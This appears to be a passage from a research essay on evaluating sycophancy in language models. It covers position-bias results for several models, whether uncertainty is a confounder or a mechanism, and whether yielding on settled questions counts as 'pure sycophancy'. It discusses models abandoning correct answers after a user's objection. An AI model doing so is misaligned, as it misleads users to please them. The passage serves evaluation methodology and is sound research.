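| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 (+0.29) | +15.3 (+0.72) |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 (+0.24) | −6.9 (−0.35) |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 (+0.15) | −12.4 (−0.60) |

Labruna and colleagues conclude that position bias is nearly absent on clear questions and grows with uncertainty. The gap in points does grow for all five models, but the log-odds suggest three different reasons. Gemma's preference barely changed, so its gap could have widened only because a small preference decided the answer on more questions. For Llama and Gemini 1.5, the preference seems to have become stronger, and for Gemini 2 and Phi-4, it reversed. Llama's result is less certain because, on questions asked without the passage, 27% of its replies were unreadable when the wrong answer came first,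 compared with 7% in the other order.

A researcher therefore can't divide Gemini 1.5's 15-point gap into separate parts due to position and difficulty, because the gap depends on both together. A correction estimated when the passage is provided would increase Phi-4's error when it isn't.

The preference also depended on the task. When asked to pick the more persuasive of two online arguments without seeing the original post, all five models favoured the second one. Gemma picked the more persuasive argument 30.2% of the time when it came first and 82.3% when it came second.

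For BoolQ, this suggests that answer position matters little when the passage clearly answers the question. The remaining questions may be few, but they are also the ones where an objection is most likely to change the model's answer. Position effects and real effects of pressure will therefore tend to appear on the same questions.

### Confounder or mechanism

Whether to adjust for uncertainty depends on the comparison and on when the uncertainty arises. Uncertainty is a confounder if a researcher compares two subjects and the model was unsure from the start about more questions in one than in the other, as in the earlier example of ordinary and dangerous biology. Huang and Zhang treat the overall effect as an average of the effects at each level of uncertainty, weighted by the share of questions at that level. To compare subjects, the researcher should use the same weights for both.

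Uncertainty is part of the mechanism if the objection itself makes the model doubt its answer. In this invented example, an objection lowers the share of answers that the model gives confidently:

| | Neutral | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong when confident | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong when unsure | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong overall | 5.8% | 21.0% |

The objection raises the error rate by 15.2 points. But if the researcher compares only answers given with equal confidence, the measured effect is zero, because the objection causes errors by changing the model's confidence and the adjustment removes that change. Adjusting for uncertainty measured before the objection avoids this problem. The researcher can also keep only settled questions, as long as they apply the result only to those questions.

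Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat another's view as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along to fit in. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compares the first to a model yielding when it is uncertain and the second to a model yielding when it knows the answer. On this view, some yielding on hard questions is reasonable and should not be counted as sycophancy. Guo and colleagues go further and call all yielding on settled questions "pure sycophancy".

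Their own results make that label doubtful, because models yielded more on settled questions when the user seemed more expert or the suggestion was more plausible. We would expect this if the models were partly treating the suggestion as evidence.

A better test would change the model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same. A researcher could ask BoolQ questions with and without their passages, follow each first answer with the same objection, and subtract the answer changes that occur when the question is neutrally asked again. If the objection overturned many more right answers without the passage, that would suggest it works partly because the model is uncertain. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a passage also gives the model something to check the objection against.
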